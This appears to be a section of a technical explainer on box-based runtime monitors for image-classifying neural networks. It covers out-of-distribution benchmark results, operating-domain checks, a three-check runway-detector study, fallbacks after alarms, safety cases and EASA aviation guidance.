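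The engineer still has to set a threshold if the monitor must accept or reject inputs. The score also doesn't fix the problem of empty corners, because an input anywhere inside a box of the predicted class scores 0 for that class. The method reduces this problem by using many small boxes, and uses the score to compensate for their tight fit.

### Benchmark results

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the method on OpenOOD, a public benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images. A network learns the classes of one collection, and the detector has to separate new images of those classes from images in other collections. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides the other collections into near and far, based on how similar they are to the first. For CIFAR-10, the near collections are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show individual objects. The far collections contain handwritten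 digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that similarity is hard to define, Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections by how well existing detectors did on them. Lower scores on the similar collections are therefore partly a result of this sorting.

The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for the averaged scores and three other methods. The first uses the network's highest class probability. The second measures the distance to the nearest training samples in feature space, which requires storing the training samples. The third, SCALE, rescales the network's internal values before scoring the output.

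| Network trained on | Other images | Highest probability | Nearest neighbours | SCALE | Boxes, count | Boxes, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | distant | 90.7 | 93.0 | 86.4 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 88.0 | 90.6 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | distant | 77.8 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 80.3 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | distant | 90.1 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
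| ImageNet, 200 classes | similar | 83.3 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | distant | 85.2 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | similar | 76.0 | 71.1 | 81.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 |

The boxes did better than nearest neighbours almost everywhere, and the margin on similar images was largest with the full ImageNet. SCALE did better than the boxes there, but its figures for CIFAR-10 are doubtful. Yahiaoui and colleagues took them from earlier publications, in which SCALE scores between 91.7 and 98.7 on three of the four distant collections. An average of 86.4 across all four would require a score of about 60 on the fourth, so the numbers may come from different networks.

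A method with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. With the full ImageNet, the count version would reject 66% of ordinary images in order to catch 95% of the similar images, and 22% in order to catch 95% of the distant images.

Averaging over classes made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the network usually predicts with high confidence. On the full ImageNet, it raised the distance score's AUROC on distant images from 91.2 to 95.1, and the count's AUROC on similar images from 75.5 to 78.6.

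Building the boxes for CIFAR-100 took about a minute, most of it spent running the network on the training images. Calculating the simple score for the whole test set took 0.8 seconds, on top of four seconds to run the network.

### Results with transformers

Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which process an image as a set of patches. They used the output of the last main block for clustering and for the boxes. On distant images, the distance score reached 92.1 and 93.0, slightly behind the best other method (92.8 and 93.2). On similar images, the count reached 82.3 and 83.0, compared with 80.1 and 79.0 for the best other method in their main comparison. They had no results for SCALE on these networks.

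The stability across networks may matter more than these small differences. ASH, a method that modifies the network's internal values, scored 95.7 on distant images with a convolutional network but only 51.6 and 44.6 with the transformers, which is no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no method that performed best on every data set, so an engineer has to test a detector on the network that will be deployed.

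### The choice of layers and clusters

The best layers depend on what the monitor should detect. These results use only the count in the predicted class. For CIFAR-100, adding boxes on three convolutional layers to those on the penultimate layer raised AUROC from 83.5 to 90.0 on distant images but lowered it from 79.6 to 77.1 on similar ones. For CIFAR-10, the same change raised AUROC from 92.5 to 95.2 on distant images and from 90.0 to 90.8 on similar ones.

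Early layers respond mainly to edges, colours and textures. Images of house numbers differ from photographs of animals in these features, but photographs of two kinds of animals may not. When the features are similar, extra bounds on early layers add noise and little useful information.

Combining all the channel summaries was also a compromise. The share of positive values alone gave the best result for CIFAR-10 on distant images (95.8, against 94.5 for the combination), but by far the worst for CIFAR-100 on similar images (72.1, against 77.5).

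Complete linkage detected distant images better than the other clustering methods, including k-means. More clusters helped on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. On CIFAR-100, more clusters slightly worsened detection of similar images, probably because the bounds of very small clusters depend too much on individual samples. With single linkage, which merges clusters by their closest members and tends to produce long chains, the number of clusters hardly mattered because the boxes stayed large.

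Yahiaoui and colleagues consider the method robust because most of these changes were small. However, they measured the changes on the same collections they used for the final results, and an engineer usually doesn't have samples of the shift that will occur in operation.

### Why similar images are harder to detect

A bus from CIFAR-100 looks much like the trucks in CIFAR-10, with wheels, windows and a road underneath. A network trained only to tell trucks from nine other classes may discard the features that separate trucks from buses, so the bus can fall inside a box built from truck features. Both datasets also come from the same larger image collection, so image style doesn't help distinguish the bus.

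A detector may succeed on distant images by recognising their style alone. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines similar collections as those that differ from the training data only in their classes, and distant ones as those that also differ obviously in style or domain. By this definition, pictures of clothes count as similar to handwritten digits because the backgrounds look alike.

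### Gradual shift in operation

Swapping one image collection for another changes the data abruptly and completely. Zhang and colleagues define an out-of-distribution source as one whose inputs almost all lie where the training distribution has practically no probability. A camera lens that slowly gets dirty doesn't meet this definition at first, because most of its pictures could still have come from the training data. A high benchmark score therefore gives little information about how early a monitor would react to the dirt.

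The standard test also contains no pictures of familiar classes under new conditions. Zhang and colleagues add them in a second test, which includes blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, drawings, and photographs collected in a slightly different way. All current detectors did considerably worse on this test. But an alarm about a blurred dog counts as a mistake in this test, because the right label is still "dog", while an engineer who needs to know when the camera has changed may want that alarm.

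AUROC also measures only how well the scores separate individual inputs, but a gradual shift may be visible only in a batch. Suppose scores are normally distributed and a dirty lens raises all of them by a fifth of a standard deviation. The AUROC for single images would then be 56%, hardly better than guessing. But the average score of 400 independent images would rise by four times its standard error, which a batch test would easily detect. An engineer could divide the range of scores into intervals and compare the counts with those from held-out training data, as in the nested-box test.

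## What box monitors catch and what they cost in use

An engineer can't tell from an AUROC how many of a model's mistakes a monitor will stop in use, or how many correct predictions it will discard. Both numbers depend on the threshold, how often the model is wrong, and above all what the monitor should reject.

A monitor can target inputs outside the specified operating conditions, inputs unlike the training data, or inputs that the model gets wrong. Suppose an operator approves the drone for landings in winds of up to 20 knots, but every landing in the training data was in winds below 12 knots. A landing at 25 knots is outside the specified conditions, whatever the training data contains. A landing at 16 knots is within them but unlike the training data, and the model may still classify it correctly. The model may also misclassify a landing at 5 knots, even if it closely resembles the training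 data.

### Operating conditions as ranges

Engineers call the specified operating conditions the operational design domain (ODD), a term from car safety. The ODD is often a box. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that detects welding defects in photographs. Experts set limits on brightness, on the part's rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and on its displacement (up to 5 millimetres). For aircraft, Torens and Gupta (2025) suggest limits on altitude, lighting and weather, and give operation between 10 am and 2 pm as an example.

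The specified domain is a box that people write down to define where the system should work, whereas the training range only records where the samples lie. Comparing the two before training shows which parts of the specified domain are empty and need more data, and which samples fall outside it and may not belong in the training set.

A single box is sometimes too simple. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that the allowed range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For example, a drone might be allowed to fly fast only at greater heights. An engineer can approximate such a rule with several boxes.

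Checking the specified conditions also requires sensors that measure them. A limit on fog is easy to specify, but a camera image doesn't include a visibility measurement.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Most research on monitors for neural networks tests whether they can detect unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor stand-in for the real task of catching wrong predictions.

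One problem is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. A network in the study classified 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% at double the original brightness factor, 55.2% at triple and 37.9% at quadruple. The images don't obviously stop belonging to the training distribution at any point in this series. By contrast, anyone with labelled images can check whether a prediction is right.

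The set of unfamiliar inputs also differs from the set of inputs a network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images to measure how much this matters, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. They tested it with two networks on 27 collections of images. Some collections contained new classes, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and others contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network.

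On new classes, the perfect detector never rejected a correct prediction, because the network had no correct answer available for those images. But in most of these tests it missed more than 7% of the errors, and all the errors it missed were on ordinary images. On altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could miss a far larger share of errors in service than in a test, because the share depends on how common those inputs are. Suppose a network misclassifies 630 of 10,000 ordinary images, and the detector flags every image of a new class but no ordinary ones. If a test adds 10,000 images of new classes, the detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only 100 such images turn up in service alongside the same ordinary images, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%.

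The choice of target also changes which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Henzinger and colleagues' boxes around internal features. The boxes caught the largest share of errors, but they showed no such advantage when the researchers scored the monitors on unfamiliar images. The comparison isn't quite even, because the boxes had no adjustable threshold, while the other monitors used the threshold that best balanced missed errors and false alarms.

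The same study tested building boxes only from training samples that the network classifies correctly. One network misclassified just 127 of 50,000 training images, but such images are often far from the rest of their class and can stretch a box considerably. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. About 68% of rejections were justified with or without them.

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is prudent when a mistake could be disastrous. Nobody can see the model's errors in operation, and an engineer can measure how well a monitor catches them only under conditions for which someone has collected labels. If the drone flies into hail and no labelled flight includes hail, the model's error rate there is unknown. The case for rejection is strongest for rare conditions, because the operator then loses little by stopping. This supports adding a check on unfamiliar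 inputs, but it doesn't justify ignoring errors on familiar ones.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) combine the two views in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They would judge a monitor by the errors it catches, but test it on every kind of unusual input that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor that works for one kind may fail for another.

### Three checks on a runway detector

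*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, reports an experiment with three checks, one for each target, on a small neural network that finds the runway in images taken during a landing. All three use ranges or boxes, but in different spaces.

The check on operating conditions compares the aircraft's position and attitude with six ranges:

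| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The full specification also requires clear daylight, distinctive markings and an unobstructed view of the runway. The check leaves out these conditions because the images had no record of weather or lighting.

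Before training, the researchers found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) fell within the six ranges, although the images came from a public data set made for runway detection. They removed the images outside the ranges and split the others by runway, with 22 runways for training and five for validation. A random split would have put near-identical views of the same runway in both groups.

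The check for unfamiliar inputs measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. The program fits a curve to the distribution of each property in the training images and cuts off the extremes, for example at the 1% quantile, to set an accepted range. It rejects an image if any property falls outside its range.

The check for model errors uses only correct detections, and draws boxes around their values in the network's last layer before the output. It runs after the network, while the other two checks can reject an image before the network processes it.

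Dario and colleagues tested the checks on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network predicts a rectangle around the runway. A prediction counts as correct if its overlap with the true rectangle is at least 70% of the total area the two cover. An image with any wrong or missing detection counts as an error.

They used three measures, each a share of all $n$ images:

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{errors rejected}}{n}$$

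$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{errors accepted}}{n}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{correct predictions rejected}}{n}$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, which was 20.2%. The table gives the results in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among the images that the checks accept.

| Checks | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
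|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Feature boxes | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Conditions and image properties | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Conditions and feature boxes | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| Image properties and feature boxes | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

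Together, the checks caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images that the network handled correctly. The last column shows the error rate among accepted images. Rejecting images at random would leave this rate at 20.2%, and the checks on operating conditions and image properties did only slightly better. Feature boxes were more selective, and the network was wrong on 38% of the images they rejected.

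Adding the image-property check to the other two raised the safety gain by 2.3 points and the availability cost by 10.8 points. Rejecting the same number of the remaining images at random would have had about the same effect. An engineer interested only in catching errors could leave this check out for ordinary images.

The check on operating conditions is still useful despite its weak link with errors, because it keeps the system within the conditions its designers specified. They may have no evidence about how the system behaves elsewhere.

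Using all three checks together gains 9.7 points, compared with 12.7 for the sum of their separate gains and about 10.2 if they caught errors independently. Dario and colleagues take the combined gain as evidence that the checks are complementary. It shows that the checks aren't redundant, but it isn't strong evidence that each specialises in a different kind of error.

The image-property check also rejected more images than expected from its cutoffs. If the fitted curves are right, removing 1% at each end of four properties should reject at most 8% of images from the training distribution. The check rejected about 18% of the images that had passed the check on operating conditions. One likely reason is that the training images show only 22 runways, so they have the same weakness as readings from 20 drone flights.

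### Noise, fog and blur

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The check on operating conditions couldn't detect these changes because the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same. The table gives some of the results for the other two checks, again as percentages of all images.

| Alteration | Errors without a monitor | Image properties: safety gain | Image properties: cost | Feature boxes: safety gain | Feature boxes: cost |
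|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, strong | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Noise, weak | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Noise, strong | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

Under strong noise, the image-property check caught every error because it rejected every image. Under weak noise, it rejected 99.8% of images, although the network still handled 68% of them correctly. The check therefore detects a noisy camera well but doesn't help predict which noisy images the network will get wrong. Dario and colleagues defend these rejections as a precaution and consider them acceptable because such images are rare in practice. At an airport with frequent fog, the same check would often make the system unavailable.

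Medium frosted blur almost doubled the network's errors, but the image-property check rejected 19.4% of the images, about the same share as without blur. The blur apparently left the four properties mostly within their usual ranges. The network was wrong on only 31% of the rejected images, compared with 38.6% of all images, so random rejection would have worked better. At the strongest setting, the check rejected 72% of images. An engineer may not know in advance which properties will reveal an alteration.

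The feature boxes did worst under strong noise, where they caught 4.7 of the 81.6 percentage points of error. Errors made up 36% of their rejections, far below the 81.6% that random rejection would give. According to Dario and colleagues, such monitors are sensitive to noise because they depend on the network that the noise disturbs. Noise may also make the network miss the runway, which leaves the boxes nothing to check. This is a good reason to check the image before running the network.

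Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability levels "remain insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems". They chose simple checks to illustrate the three targets, and their detector was a reduced version of an older model, so these figures aren't the best that monitors can achieve. The figures still show why an engineer should measure rejected correct predictions as well as caught errors.

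### What a system does after an alarm

Rejecting a prediction is safe only if the system can manage without it. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors don't investigate the response to an alarm.

The most common response to an alarm is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect model. This works for some control tasks but is difficult when the model interprets camera images, because there may be no simpler way to find a pedestrian or a runway. Many systems therefore hand control to a person or stop. Both can be dangerous, because a driver may not react in time and emergency braking on a motorway can cause a collision.

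The fallback has to be designed from the start. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) cites the safety standard ISO 21448, which emphasises defining the operating conditions, detecting when the system has left them, and triggering safe fallback behaviour.

Some alarms allow a less drastic response. If the camera has failed, the system can use a backup, and if the image is hazy, software may be able to remove the haze before the model runs again. The system can also give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" when it can't distinguish a car from a truck. None of this helps much with a completely new kind of object, for which the model has no correct class. A readable box can help in choosing the response, because a brightness value above the box's range suggests a problem with the light or the camera.

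A landing system might also skip a rejected image and wait for the next one. With all three checks, the runway monitor rejected 41% of images. Successive images from one approach look nearly the same, so a rejection is likely to persist. Five rejections in a row would therefore probably be more common than the 1% or so expected if each were independent. Dario and colleagues judged each image separately, so their results don't show how long an aircraft would go without a usable prediction.

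The operator can store rejected inputs, have people label them, and use them to retrain or test the model. Ferreira and colleagues note that this makes later versions safer but gives no immediate protection. Storing only rejected inputs also makes the data set one-sided, because it leaves out errors on inputs the monitor accepted, such as those under medium frosted blur. Labelling a random sample of accepted inputs as well would help find these errors.

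### Box evidence in a safety case

To decide whether the remaining errors are tolerable, someone has to consider the whole system. In many industries, developers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular operating context. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a method for building one around a machine-learning component. Their method, AMLAS, has six stages:

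1. Define the component's role, its operating context and the hazards.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Show that the data is suitable for training, validation and testing.
4. Justify how the developers trained the model.
5. Verify the model on inputs that it hasn't seen.
6. Show that the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is part of the system.

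The specified ranges belong to the first stage, and box methods mainly supply evidence for the third and the last stages. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety argument is valid only while its stated context holds, and checking operating conditions in service tests whether it still does.

For the drone, the main claim might be that the landing classifier is acceptably safe in winds of up to 20 knots. One supporting claim would be that the training data covers this whole range, and the evidence would be the number of flights in each combination of wind speed and height. Another would be that the drone responds safely if the wind exceeds 20 knots, and the evidence would be tests of the monitor and the fallback. The case should also state its assumptions, for instance that flights are independent of each other.

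A weak monitor is hard to hide in an argument of this kind. With a residual hazard of 10.5%, the developers of the runway system would have to explain how the aircraft stays safe when all three checks accept an error on about one image in ten. AMLAS is also iterative, so the developers can go back and collect more data for any conditions in which the model fails its tests.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

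European aviation rules are moving in the same direction but are still incomplete. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, is guidance that anticipates future requirements. It treats the operational design domain as the framework for selecting training data and monitoring data in operation. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, and invited comments until 12 August. EASA still described Issue 03 as a proposal in September.

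EASA is developing the binding framework separately. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, draft specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation.

EASA explained the draft's approach to data in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*. Organisations would have to define the operational domain, ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent it, and monitor the system continuously in service. The draft doesn't allow a certified system to learn during operation, so an engineer who wants to retrain a model after an alarm would have to do so offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

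For a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions that regulators could ask applicants, including how they ensured that their data was representative and how they detect data drift after deployment. Box methods can help answer both, but representative data may still be incomplete. If gusty landings make up 0.1% of flights, a data set of 1,000 flights can match that share with only one gusty landing. Developers can check representativeness by comparing shares in the data with those in real operations, and completeness by setting a minimum count for each combination of conditions.

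The guidance also calls for more than input checks. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA distinguishes monitoring of the input, the output and the system's internal representation of the situation, and the last still lacks an established method. The paper proposes checking whether the network has detected the meaningful features its prediction relies on. Feature boxes also check internal values, but a value within its bounds doesn't prove that the network has recognised a feature such as the runway's edges.

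Industry standards are also unfinished. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, has worked on guidelines for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning, named both ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE had also scheduled a report with supporting information for June 2027.
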